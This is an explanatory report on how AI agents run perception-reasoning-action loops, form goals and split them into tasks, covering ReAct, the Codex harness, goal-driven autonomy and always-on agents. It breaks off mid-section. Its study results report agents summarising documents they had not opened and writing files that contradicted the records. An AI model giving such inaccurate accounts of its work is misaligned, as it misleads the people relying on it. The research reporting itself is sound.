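# Perception-reasoning-action loops in agentic AI: how agents form goals, split them into tasks and revise them as the environment changes

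## What is a perception-reasoning-action loop?

A perception-reasoning-action loop is a cycle in which a system takes in information about its surroundings, works out what to do, acts, and takes in the result before starting again. Roboticists have described machines this way since the 1960s. Since about 2022, people have also described software built on large language models this way. These models generate text and, when connected to suitable software, can run commands, search the web or edit files.

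*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines an autonomous agent as a system that uses the loop to complete tasks in open-ended environments without human intervention. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the loop more modestly, to distinguish an agent from a workflow or a single prompt. This is the safer starting point because many systems that run the loop still stop to ask a person for permission.

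### Terms and notation

An *agent* is a system that observes an environment and acts on it in repeated steps to pursue a goal. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that it can observe or affect, which for a software agent includes files, websites, people and other agents. An *observation* is what the agent receives from the environment at one step, such as the output of a command or a message from a user. The *state* is the agent's current information about the world, its goals and its progress, which can be wrong or out of date.

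A *goal* is an outcome the agent pursues. A *task* is a unit of work derived from a goal and specific enough to execute, and an *action* is what the agent does to the environment in carrying out a task. "Keep the shop stocked" is a goal, "order ten units from the usual supplier" is a task, and submitting the order form is an action. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), which builds a measure of autonomy on this vocabulary, also separates goals from tasks by whether the agent can execute them directly.

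With *t* counting the passes, one pass of the loop has four steps:

- sₜ = update(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)
- Gₜ = revise(Gₜ₋₁, sₜ)
- Kₜ = derive(Gₜ, sₜ)
- aₜ = choose(Kₜ, sₜ)

The agent first computes its new state s from the old state, its last action a and the new observation o. It then revises its set of goals G based on that state, derives a set of tasks K from the goals, and chooses an action. The action changes the environment, which produces another observation, and the loop repeats. A language-model agent can choose different actions from the same state on different runs, because the model usually samples its output from a probability distribution.

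Published versions of the loop are often more compact. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, uses only two lines, one to update the state and one to draw an action from it, because he counts the goal as part of the state. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use four linked functions: perception, memory update, planning and action. They use "state" for the true condition of the environment and "memory" for what the agent holds, so readers comparing papers have to check which meaning of "state" applies. Neither formulation gives goals their own symbol. This is valid, since goals are among the things an agent holds, but it makes a change of goal look the same in the notation as a change of information. This report's four-step version keeps the two separate.

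### Why the agent needs a state

An agent usually needs more than the latest observation to choose its action, because a single observation almost never shows everything relevant about the environment. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore treat the agent as working inside a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions in which the true situation changes from step to step and the decision-maker sees only part of it. For example, the output of a test does not show a coding agent which files it edited ten steps earlier or what the user asked for, so the state carries this information forward.

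The update must also account for the agent's last action, because the same observation can mean different things. If the agent has just deleted the files in a folder, finding it empty confirms that the deletion worked, but an empty folder is unexpected if the agent only asked for a listing.

A thermostat also runs a loop. It reads the temperature, compares the reading with a set point, switches the heating on or off, and reads again. But a person chooses the set point, and no reading can change it. In the notation above, G is a constant and the choice of action is a fixed comparison, so the thermostat cannot revise its goal or derive new tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), similarly excludes fixed automation scripts from its definition of an agent because they do not revise their behaviour as observations change.

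The contrast is only partial, because many agents have a fixed top-level goal and change only the goals beneath it. Trumpler and colleagues set up their test agents this way, with three standing goals that the agents could not delete and a task list that they could add to and prune freely.

### Three passes of a stock-keeping agent

The following example is invented, except for its opening stock of 16 units and its demand figures of 4, 8 and 12, which match the settings of a simulated beer supply chain that Trumpler and colleagues used in their experiments.

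An agent manages the stock of one product in one shop. The owner has given it a single goal, to serve every customer from stock without holding more than necessary. The agent reviews the stock on the shelf and on order once a week, and new orders take two weeks to arrive. It therefore aims to have enough units on the shelf and on order to meet three weeks of expected demand, which covers the two-week delivery and the week until the next review. After each week, it sets its new forecast to the average of the old forecast and the demand it has just observed.

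| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 16 units on the shelf; last week's demand was 4 | Demand was 8 | Demand was 12 |
| State | Forecast 4 a week; nothing on order | 8 on the shelf; forecast (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 | Shelf empty; 4 units owed to customers; 10 on order; forecast (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 |
| Goals | Serve every customer without excess stock | The same, plus a sub-goal: raise cover to 3 × 6 = 18 | The same, plus two sub-goals: raise cover to 3 × 9 = 27, and clear the 4 units owed |
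| Tasks | Read the sales record in a week's time | Order the missing 18 − 8 = 10 units | Order the missing 27 − (10 − 4) = 21 units; ask the supplier to hurry the first delivery; write to the waiting customers |
| Action | Wait | Order 10 | Order 21, leaving the other tasks for the next passes |

In the first pass, the agent needs 3 × 4 = 12 units and has 16, so it has no reason to order. In the second pass, it observes 8 where it expected 4. Because of this discrepancy, the agent revises its forecast, sets a sub-goal based on the new forecast, and adds a task that did not exist a week before.

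The third pass shows why the agent needs to keep state. The new observation is only a sales figure and doesn't include the ten units on order. An agent that had lost track of them would compute 27 − (0 − 4) and order 31 units instead of 21. The pass also contains the only step that a simple reordering formula could not have supplied. The formula only gives order quantities, so the agent has to use the owner's goal and its own view of the situation to come up with the idea of clearing the units owed to customers and writing to a supplier to do so.

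The agent ran the loop correctly every time but still did its job badly, because its forecasting rule overreacted. Demand rose from 4 to 12, while the agent's orders went from 0 to 10 to 21. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect, in which small swings in demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain.

### Earlier designs: plans, reflexes and intentions

The oldest form of the loop in robotics is sense-plan-act. The robot combines its sensor data into a single model of the world, plans its next move from that model, executes the move, and senses again. The usual example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Most of the effort in this design goes into the model and the planning. This works while the robot's surroundings stay the same, but if they change before it finishes planning, it acts on an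 outdated plan.

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and others answered with reactive designs, which had no central plan or model. A reactive robot runs many behaviours at once, each linking sensing directly to action. One steers away from obstacles and another heads for an open space, each using the sensor data it needs. These robots cope well with changing surroundings but are poorly equipped to pursue goals that require several steps in the right order. Hybrid designs soon combined planning with reactive control. A planner splits the mission into subtasks and picks a behaviour for each, and the behaviours then run reactively.

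Belief-desire-intention agents have roots in both philosophy and engineering. In the 1980s, the philosopher of action Michael Bratman argued that beliefs and desires alone do not explain how people with limited time manage to act. Once formed, an intention rules out competing options and saves a person from deliberating again at every moment. Computer scientists, including Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, turned the idea into software architectures in which beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are outcomes it would favour, and intentions are outcomes it has committed to bringing about. In the notation used here, beliefs belong to s, G is divided into desires and intentions, and the plans attached to intentions supply K. Trumpler and colleagues place their notion of state in this tradition. Sense-plan-act lacks the tradition's idea of commitment, meaning how long an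 agent keeps to a plan before reconsidering it, and a bare four-step loop has no term for it.

### ReAct and the interleaving of thought and action

Early work with language models tended to cover either reasoning or action. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer but can't observe or act on anything outside its own text. Other systems had a model issue actions without writing any reasoning between them. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had the model produce both reasoning and actions in a single sequence.

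Yao and colleagues make a small change to the formal description of an agent. At step *t*, an agent chooses its next action based on its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which is the record of everything it has observed and done so far. Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, and call an element of L a thought. A thought's only effect is to lengthen the context, which the model reads when it writes the next thought or action. It doesn't change the environment or return an observation. A thought is in effect an action on the agent's own state, and its listed uses (splitting up the goal, tracking progress, adjusting the plan after an exception) cover most of the second and third steps of the loop.

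They tested the method on PaLM-540B, a Google model, by putting a few worked examples in its prompt without changing its weights. One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, in which the agent has to find and use objects, for instance to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. On 134 games that the examples did not cover, the best of six prompts with thoughts succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt with actions alone. Results with thoughts varied by prompt, with an average of 57% and a low of 48%. Without thoughts, the model often failed to split the goal correctly or lost track of the state of the game. In one game, it did not register that a sink basin held no pepper shaker and kept issuing actions that could not work.

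The results on question answering were less favourable. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, interleaved reasoning and acting scored 27.4%, acting alone 25.7% and reasoning alone 29.4%. Yao and colleagues examined 200 runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning steps caused 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of the failures of the interleaved method. Faulty reasoning caused 47% of the interleaved failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and in one frequent pattern the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Contact with an environment gave the model facts to work from, but the rigid alternation of thought, action and observation seems to have limited how freely it could reason.

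*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for these gains. It attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms upset the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, and it means the 71% does not prove that written thoughts improve planning. The objection applies less to the loop as a way of building agents because, according to Guo and colleagues, developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself, which reduces the dependence on worked examples.

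### One turn of a current agent

An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a *harness*, the software that builds the model's input, executes its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is structured text in which the model proposes an operation for the harness to carry out and gives its arguments, such as a command to run.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineering post, describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. One turn goes as follows.

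1. The harness assembles the input as a list. It contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, a note of the current directory, and finally the user's request. In Bolin's example the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file.
2. The harness sends the list to the model. The model returns some reasoning and a tool call, in this case a shell command that prints the README.
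3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness appends the reasoning, the call and the command's output to the end of the list, and sends the whole list to the model again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user in place of a tool call. The turn is then over and control goes back to the user.

The command's output is the observation oₜ, the tool call is the action aₜ, and the list is the state. Codex sends self-contained requests and doesn't rely on a conversation stored on the server, so anything the model should consider about earlier steps has to be in the list. Files the agent has written are part of the environment, and the agent has to read them again if their contents have dropped out of the list or someone else has changed them.

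Because each call resends everything before it, the total amount of data sent grows quadratically, as Bolin acknowledges. If every call adds *k* tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), then *n* calls send k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. A hypothetical turn of 100 calls, each adding 1,000 tokens, would send 5.05 million tokens for 100,000 tokens of distinct material. The computation needed to run the model does not have to grow quadratically, because each new list begins with an exact copy of the old one and the servers can reuse the work they have already done on it.

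Changing an early item in the list would prevent this reuse, so the harness usually records changes to the agent's state by adding new items. If the working directory changes mid-conversation, for example, the harness appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place. The list can then contain two contradictory statements, and the model has to rely on the later one. The context window also limits how much text the model can take into account in one call, so when the list passes a set threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may lose information.

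A turn of Codex ends when the model writes a message to the user, which Bolin notes may be a question. Nothing in this basic loop checks that the goal has been reached. Other designs use different stopping conditions but also lack this check. Yao and colleagues gave their agent a "finish" action for question answering and limited it to seven steps on HotpotQA, while the agents of Trumpler and colleagues end their week by calling a tool named "done". A developer who wants the end of a run to depend on the result has to add a check, such as a test suite that must pass. Guo and colleagues assign such checks to a separate part of the harness, which they call the verification and governance layer.

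### Stages are functions, and their number varies

In Codex, a single call to the model may handle perception, goal revision and planning together. For example, the model may interpret the last output, drop one approach, settle on another and write the next command. In the notation above, one call can compute *revise*, *derive* and *choose*, along with part of *update*. Codex also gives the model a tool for recording and updating a plan, which makes the task list a separate, readable object. If the model doesn't use this tool, the tasks exist only in its reasoning text, or the reader has to infer them from the commands.

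Authors divide the loop in different ways. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* has three steps (gather context, take action, observe outcome), with no separate step for reasoning. Guo and colleagues list five operations: perception, state maintenance, reasoning and decision-making, action, and feedback adaptation. Alenezi also lists five, but he makes observing the result a separate stage and puts the memory update last. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) list eight in *A Survey on Agentic Security*. They separate reasoning from planning and planning from action selection, and they add retrieval of stored information near the start and reflection on the agent's own output at the end. They note that many systems do not run all eight, since simple tool-calling agents skip planning and reflection, and that an agent may repeat selection, execution and observation many times within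 one plan.

These schemes are compatible and serve different purposes. Shahriar and colleagues use a finer division to identify the point at which an attack takes hold, while a coarse one is enough for a glossary. Guo and colleagues show how functions relate to parts by mapping their five operations onto six components of a harness, and the mapping is many-to-many. Perception, for example, involves both the interface that turns raw signals into text and the context manager that selects which of that text the model reads. An engineer can therefore change what an agent perceives by modifying either component, even if neither is named "perception".

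The stages of the loop are hard to observe from outside because a trace, the time-ordered record of a run, lists model calls, tool calls and their results without dividing them into stages. Actions are easy to count in a trace. Tasks can be counted if the agent writes them down, which Trumpler and colleagues required of their agents by giving them tools to create and update entries in a task store. Goals are harder to identify, and the schemes above help little because none includes a stage in which the agent revises its goals. Guo and colleagues go furthest in leaving goals out of the loop, treating the goal as an external condition on the run rather than a component of the agent. Trumpler and colleagues also allow goals to arise inside the loop, as intermediate objectives that the agent generates while it plans.

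## Where do an agent's goals come from?

An agent's goals can come from five sources. A user can delegate a goal outright or make a vague request that the agent has to interpret. The agent can also derive a sub-goal while planning, form a new goal after an unexpected event, or propose a goal that nobody asked for. The agent handles all five in the same step of the loop, Gₜ = revise(Gₜ₋₁, sₜ), because even a user's instruction reaches it as an observation and enters its state before changing its goals. The sources differ in what prompts the new goal and who decides its content, as further invented examples from the shop show.

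| Source | What prompts the goal | Who settles its content | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | An instruction | The user | Serve every customer without excess stock |
| Vague request | An instruction | Mostly the agent | "See how the shop is doing" becomes a goal of selling off old stock |
| Planning | A gap between the state and an existing goal | The agent, to serve the existing goal | Raise cover to 18 units |
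| Unexpected event | An observation that contradicts an expectation | The agent, often using its designers' rules | A delivery arrives damaged, and the agent sets out to learn why |
| Own proposal | A timer, an idle period or a routine check | The agent, usually under a standing objective | Find out whether rival suppliers are cheaper |

### Delegated goals and vague requests

Research on language-model agents usually assumes that the user gives the agent its goal. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) writes this standard setting as aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ, g). The agent draws its next action aₜ from a policy π, which depends on the history Hₜ of observations and actions and on the user's goal g. The goal has no time index, so it stays the same throughout the run. A reward function gives the whole run 1 if it achieved g and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets no reward for discovering something useful but unrelated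 to g.

A vague request leaves most of the goal g open. Scholars of public administration have long studied the same situation in human staff, who must use discretion because rules don't settle every case. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested how language-model agents use such discretion. They built four folders of realistic working documents, covering a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each folder contained "decision levers", which were unresolved matters, such as a pending review or a gap in the data, whose correct resolution the experimenters could check against the records. The agents had up to 50 turns, in which they could read and write files, run restricted Python code and end the run. Nothing in the folders changed unless the agent changed it.

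When explicitly asked to write a short summary of the files, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs. They opened the main records in only 50.0% of them, so many agents summarised documents they had not read. Kozachek and Srivastava also tried a vague prompt: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Agents given this prompt usually found something that needed doing but did not adopt it as a goal. Across nine models, they read the records in 90% of runs and named at least one decision lever in 59%, but worked on one in only 3.1%. In 32% of the runs, the agent stated in its reasoning that it needed an instruction.

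A tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, behaved very differently. It worked on a lever in 87% of its runs under the vague prompt, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Most of the other models were small or old by late 2026, so the 3.1% is a poor guide to what the strongest current agents would do. The test also gave agents no way to message a user, so a run that would have ended in a sensible question counts as inaction.

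### Sub-goals derived by planning

Classical planning gives the clearest account of how one goal produces another. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) represents a state s as a set of facts and a goal g as a set of facts the agent wants to be true. The agent has achieved the goal when g ⊆ s. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), a set a⁺ of facts it adds, and a set a⁻ of facts it removes. Executing it turns s into (s \ a⁻) ∪ a⁺.

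When an action would achieve the goal but some of its preconditions do not yet hold, those missing preconditions, pre(a) \ s, become a sub-goal. For example, a convoy can deliver equipment by unloading it, which requires the convoy to be in port and a berth to be free. If the berth is free but the convoy is still at sea, the sub-goal is to reach the port. The planner can apply the same reasoning to that sub-goal, and so on until it reaches actions that are possible now.

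Language-model agents derive sub-goals less formally. *The Shadow Self* (2026) gives the example of HuggingGPT, in which a language model parses a user's request, plans a list of tasks and picks a specialised model for each. The open-source projects Auto-GPT and BabyAGI went further by having the model repeatedly generate goals, solve subtasks and prompt itself to continue. A language model can propose sub-goals whose preconditions and effects no engineer has specified, but this method doesn't guarantee that a sub-goal is necessary or that achieving it brings the original goal closer. The agent still has to split each sub-goal into executable tasks. Over a long run, a sub-goal can also displace the original goal.

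### Goal-driven autonomy: new goals after unexpected events

Planning takes the original goal as given. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013) collects work on agents that can also reason about which goals to pursue. Such agents are useful when designers cannot specify the right goal for every situation in advance, for instance because actions fail or opportunities arise.

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the best-known framework of this kind. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe a version of it using the example of a naval convoy delivering equipment. A planner gives the agent a plan and the observations it should expect while carrying the plan out. The agent then runs a four-step cycle.

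1. **Discrepancy detection.** The agent compares its observations with its expectations and records any discrepancy, *d*. An escort vessel reports an unknown contact that the plan did not predict.
2. **Explanation.** The agent generates an explanation, χ, of the discrepancy. To fill in the example, the contact might be a fishing boat off its usual course or a hostile ship.
3. **Goal formulation.** The agent uses *d* and χ to generate a set of possible new goals. It could abort the mission and take the convoy back to the port it left, or it could hold the convoy and send escort vessels to identify the contact.
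4. **Goal management.** The agent chooses which goal to pursue next. Dannenhauer and colleagues call this step goal selection. The broader term also covers keeping track of goals that have to wait, such as the delivery.

Designers have used different rules for the final choice. ICARUS, a cognitive architecture, gives each goal a priority from zero to ten. MIDCA, another architecture, uses the ratio of a goal's expected benefit to its expected cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that identifying the contact has a benefit of 60 and a cost of 20, while turning back has a benefit of 80 and a cost of 100. The ratios are 3 and 0.8, so the agent sends the escorts. If a different explanation of the same observation makes a hostile ship much more likely, the benefit of turning back might rise to 400, which raises its ratio to 4, and the convoy turns round.

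Dannenhauer and colleagues use a simpler rule in their own system, which picks the goal the agent is closest to achieving. This rule could favour turning back when a convoy has just left port, regardless of how dangerous the contact is. They chose it because they were studying expectations rather than priorities.

### Why replanning is sometimes not enough

An agent that replans looks for another route to the same goal. A goal-driven agent can do this too, but it can also decide that its current goal is wrong for the moment.

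A simulated driving agent by Bobrow, Brinn, Burstein and Laddaga, in the collection by Aha and colleagues, shows why goal reasoning matters. The car starts a turn on a patch of ice and doesn't respond as expected. Without goal reasoning, the agent keeps trying to follow its route, turns the wheel further and crashes into a building. With goal reasoning, it suspends the route and pursues its safety goals of regaining control and avoiding a crash. It misses the turn, stops safely beyond the ice and plans a new route. It also adds ice to its list of road hazards, so it drives around the next patch.

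The safety goals came from the designers, who had put them in the background from the start, and the surprise activated them. Much of what this literature calls forming a goal is selecting or adapting something a designer has already supplied, which is one reason these agents were easier to predict than agents built on language models.

### The ARTUE experiments

Molineaux and colleagues implemented goal-driven autonomy in an agent called ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events. It combined environment monitoring, explanation, goal generation and goal management with hierarchical task network planning, which splits large tasks into smaller ones. They tested it on scenarios in the TAO Sandbox, a simulation for training US Navy officers. Such simulations are hard for a planner because the agent sees only part of the situation, opponents may be hostile, and events occur that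 the agent did not cause.

ARTUE performed well, and Molineaux and colleagues found that each of its components was necessary for that result. The finding about components is more informative than the overall performance because it supports the framework's claim that an agent needs explanation and goal management as well as a good planner. However, the agent's own designers ran the tests, in a simulation. Three years later, Aha and colleagues wrote that goal reasoning was still in its early stages and had no mature applications.

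### A version for language-model agents

*Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) adapts the framework to language-model agents. Case-based reasoning solves a problem by retrieving a similar past problem and adapting its solution. The paper's design has two stores of past cases. The first links a state and a goal to a plan and an expected state. The second links mismatches to goals that would be appropriate responses.

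1. The agent starts pursuing its initial goal.
2. After a set time, it retrieves the expected state from the first store and observes the actual state.
3. If the two are the same, it carries on and checks again later.
4. If they differ, it computes the mismatch and retrieves a goal for that mismatch from the second store.
5. It pursues the retrieved goal.

The agent can also learn. When a new goal proves to be a good enough response to a mismatch, the agent adds the mismatch and the goal as a pair to the second store for future use.

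Hatalis and colleagues list explanation among the four components of goal-driven autonomy, but their algorithm skips it and goes straight from mismatch to goal. This omission is significant because the same mismatch can have different causes that call for different responses. The driver's car, for example, could fail to slow down because of ice or because its brakes have broken. The algorithm also has no list of waiting goals, so nothing in it returns the convoy to its delivery once the escorts have identified the contact. In addition, the first store holds the state expected *after* the agent has achieved its goal, so the comparison, read literally, would find a mismatch at every check before then. A working version would need expectations for the intermediate stages.

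Hatalis and colleagues did not test the algorithm, so it is best treated as a design proposal. They cite experiments from 2010 in which a case-based agent outperformed a rule-based version and agents that only replanned, but those experiments took place in a game and did not involve language models.

There is some evidence that language-model agents have trouble with the transition that the algorithm is supposed to handle. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes a run in which an agent working with a set of simulated apps listed the available commands, including one called "solution", and then moved on to the phone commands without checking what "solution" did. Agents were able to use a solution when they were given one. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they solved 61.67% of tasks when the researchers inserted the solution into their first reasoning step, and 76.25%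 when the researchers put it in the task prompt.

In goal-driven autonomy terms, the agent had the unexpected observation in its state but never formed a goal about it. Whether this is a failure depends on the case. A user who asks an agent to solve a problem may not want it to open a file containing the answer, but ignoring an unknown ship near a convoy would be much harder to defend.

### Goals that nobody requested

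Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, is the usual early example of a language-model agent that proposes its own goals. It gave GPT-4 a description of the character's possessions, surroundings and past successes and failures, and GPT-4 proposed the next task. The agent wrote programs to carry out these tasks and stored the ones that worked as skills for later use. No player chose the individual tasks, but the designers' prompt included a standing objective to discover as many different things as possible.

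*Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model–Driven AI Systems* (Su, 2026) makes proposing goals a separate stage. The agent forms a question from its internal state, its observations of the environment and its interactions with other agents, then turns the question into a task. A question can arise when a measurement leaves its normal range, written as |e − ē| > ε, where e is the current value, ē the learned normal value and ε the tolerance. This resembles discrepancy detection, except that the agent watches for anything abnormal rather than for departures from a particular plan.

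Su tested the idea in a simulation where several agents shared a food supply that regrows, and counted how often agents went without eating. Over 20 simulated days, agents whose prompts covered the environment and the other agents had over 60% fewer such events than agents whose prompts covered the environment but not the other agents. The comparison varied what the agents considered when forming questions, so it shows the value of considering other agents, but not that forming questions first works better than giving agents sensible tasks. Su's agents also have a standing objective, "living better", which he defines as maximising their utility over time.

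*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a more practical case. When the system detects that the user has been away for more than 30 minutes, the agent starts choosing its own tasks, using built-in routines for checking its surroundings and improving itself. Its policy allows it to inspect, report, create tools and carry out reversible maintenance on the local machine, but not to make payments, publish anything externally or make destructive changes to the system. The user gives no instruction at that point, but the designers have already decided what kinds of goal the agent may choose.

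In all three systems, the agent proposes specific goals under an objective or policy that someone else wrote. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their survey, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, that agentic systems still depend on external instructions. Researchers have also tried removing the standing objective.

### Agents left without a task

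In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google with no assigned task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The agents could store and retrieve memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly and usually didn't start conversations. At the end of each cycle, the agent's response became a note to itself for the next cycle.

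Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 studied ant colonies and invented an algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark paths to avoid. It then wrote a simulation, which it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. In four runs, the agent investigated its own workings. In one of these, a Gemini agent wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In the remaining seven, the agent wrote philosophical reflections on its own nature.

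The pattern depended strongly on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 followed the project pattern, all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 followed the philosophical one, and the three runs of Grok 4 each followed a different pattern. Szeider attributes these tendencies to training data and the models' design rather than to self-awareness. Three runs per model is a small sample, and his settings, which make a model's output vary relatively little, may explain part of the consistency.

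The agents also had more instructions than the title suggests. The system prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to proactively choose what to explore. The software started a new cycle after every response, so an agent could not stop. In the Gemini run, the operator told the agent that its purpose was to explore without guidance and that it had to generate its own goals. The experiment shows which goals these models choose when told to choose one, but not whether they would choose one without that instruction.

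In their main experiment, Kozachek and Srivastava used shorter prompts and found much less activity. Agents worked in the four public-service folders under one of three open-ended prompts, such as "Do what you want" or "You have no assigned task". They read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced an artifact or a self-chosen task in only 18.7%.

| Outcome | Share of open-ended runs |
|---|---|
| Wrote no file and ran until the limit | 80.3% |
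| Read at least five of the main files, wrote nothing and stopped | 2.7% |
| Wrote only generic or near-empty files | 6.3% |
| Wrote something checkable that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

In an almost empty folder, 16.0% of runs produced something, which is not significantly different from the 18.7% when real work was present. The rate varied far more between models than between settings, from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90.0% for Apertus-8B. Apertus was not especially useful, however, since 64% of its runs that wrote a file produced only generic text.

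Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's experiment, it spent ten cycles on inquiry or reflection in all three of its runs, whereas only 32.2% of its open-ended runs in the public-service folders produced something. The gap comes partly from the different prompts and software and partly from what the researchers counted. An agent that spent fifty turns reflecting on its own nature without writing a file or setting itself a task would fit one of Szeider's patterns, but Kozachek and Srivastava would count it as unproductive. Together, the studies give little support to the idea that language-model agents reliably form useful goals of their own when left alone.

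Some users prefer an agent that does nothing to one that shows poor initiative. Kozachek and Srivastava describe a European university that used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. The university picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, because none of the files it wrote were generic or contradicted the records. When it had no task, the model tended to write that it needed an instruction.

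### Always-on products

In autumn 2026, several companies were selling agents that run in the background rather than waiting for a user to open a chat. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reported that OpenAI launched its version, called dots, on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and connects to the user's apps. It has three ways to start work without a new message from the user.

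The simplest source of a goal is a schedule. A dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents, can check a calendar every morning and report the day's events. The second source is an event in a connected app. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can respond to certain events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, and *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Search Engine Journal) reports that a dot can carry out such checks across the user's apps. *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (Digital Trends, 2026) repeats OpenAI's example of a dot that starts to investigate a bug as soon as someone mentions it in Slack.

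The third is what OpenAI calls proactive research, in which the dot looks for useful updates before the user asks for anything. Search Engine Journal reports that in this mode the dot can read the sources it has permission to use and keep notes for itself. Its tools for this research cannot directly message anyone else, edit anything through a plugin, or operate a browser or computer. Users can set custom rules about what a dot may do independently, but those rules cannot lift these limits. Outside this mode, OpenAI requires explicit consent before sensitive actions such as changing passwords or permanently deleting data.

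A schedule or an event determines when the agent starts, not where its goal comes from. The morning calendar check is a delegated goal with a delayed start, because the user chose it in advance. A dot that watches Slack for bugs on the user's instructions also has a delegated goal, although it may have to interpret what counts as a bug. Only proactive research clearly lets the agent choose what to look for, and OpenAI has restricted that mode to reading and taking notes. Counting every start without a new message as a self-proposed goal would greatly overestimate the agent's independence.

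The dot's memory complicates the distinction. A dot retains information from connected apps even after the user disconnects them, so something it found during proactive research could influence how it interprets a later instruction. The user would have no simple way to find out, because users cannot view or edit individual memories, according to Search Engine Journal.

### Do derived goals belong to the agent?

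People disagree about whether a goal that an agent derives from someone else's instruction is the agent's own. The argument that it is depends on how much the instruction leaves open. The shop owner asked for enough stock to serve every customer and never mentioned writing to the supplier. The agent came up with that goal, stored it and acted on it, and nobody could have predicted the letter from the owner's instruction alone. Dannenhauer and colleagues treat autonomy as the ability to formulate new goals independently and change them when necessary, which doesn't require the agent to have chosen its first goal. Likewise, an employee who decides to phone a supplier because her manager wants full shelves has formed an intention of her own.

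An objection is that the derived goal matters only because of the instruction. If the owner closes the shop, the agent has no reason to write to the supplier, and it never had a stake in the outcome. The employee has other concerns, such as keeping her job or treating customers fairly, and she can weigh her manager's instruction against them and refuse it.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter condition for agency than the engineering definition does. It describes agents as "systems that things can be up to". A framework that includes the agent's accessible history has to shape the agent's goals, and those goals and the agent's actions have to shape the framework in turn. An agent that starts each run with an empty memory would struggle to meet this condition, while one that builds on its past decisions comes closer. The paper considers the generative agents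 of Park and colleagues (2023), simulated characters with memories who live in a small virtual town. Park and colleagues compared these characters to animated Disney figures and denied that they had genuine agency.

The disagreement is about what makes a goal an agent's own. A useful requirement is that the agent can weigh the goal against its other goals or values and drop it for that reason. Requiring that a goal have no outside origin is less useful because very few human goals would qualify, since people acquire theirs from parents, employers and friends. The driving agent meets the first requirement in a limited way when it suspends its route to avoid a crash, although its designers supplied both goals and the rule for switching between them. By this standard, most goals that current agents derive from instructions are the agents' own only in the weaker sense that the agents formulated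 them and act on them. That sense is enough for measuring autonomy, because an observer can record which goals came from the user and which the agent added without deciding whether the agent has any stake in them.

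## How is a goal split into tasks?

In the third step of the loop, the agent splits its goal into tasks and works out which tasks depend on others. Engineers can write the rules for this step in advance, or a language model can propose the tasks during the run.

### Hierarchical task networks

Hierarchical task network planning, which ARTUE used in its naval simulations, relies on rules that engineers write in advance. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) defines its main parts.

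- A *primitive task* is one the agent can execute directly, such as picking up a mug.
- A *compound task* is too large to execute directly. *HDDL* (2019), which presents a language for describing planning problems, treats it as only a name that points to possible replacements.
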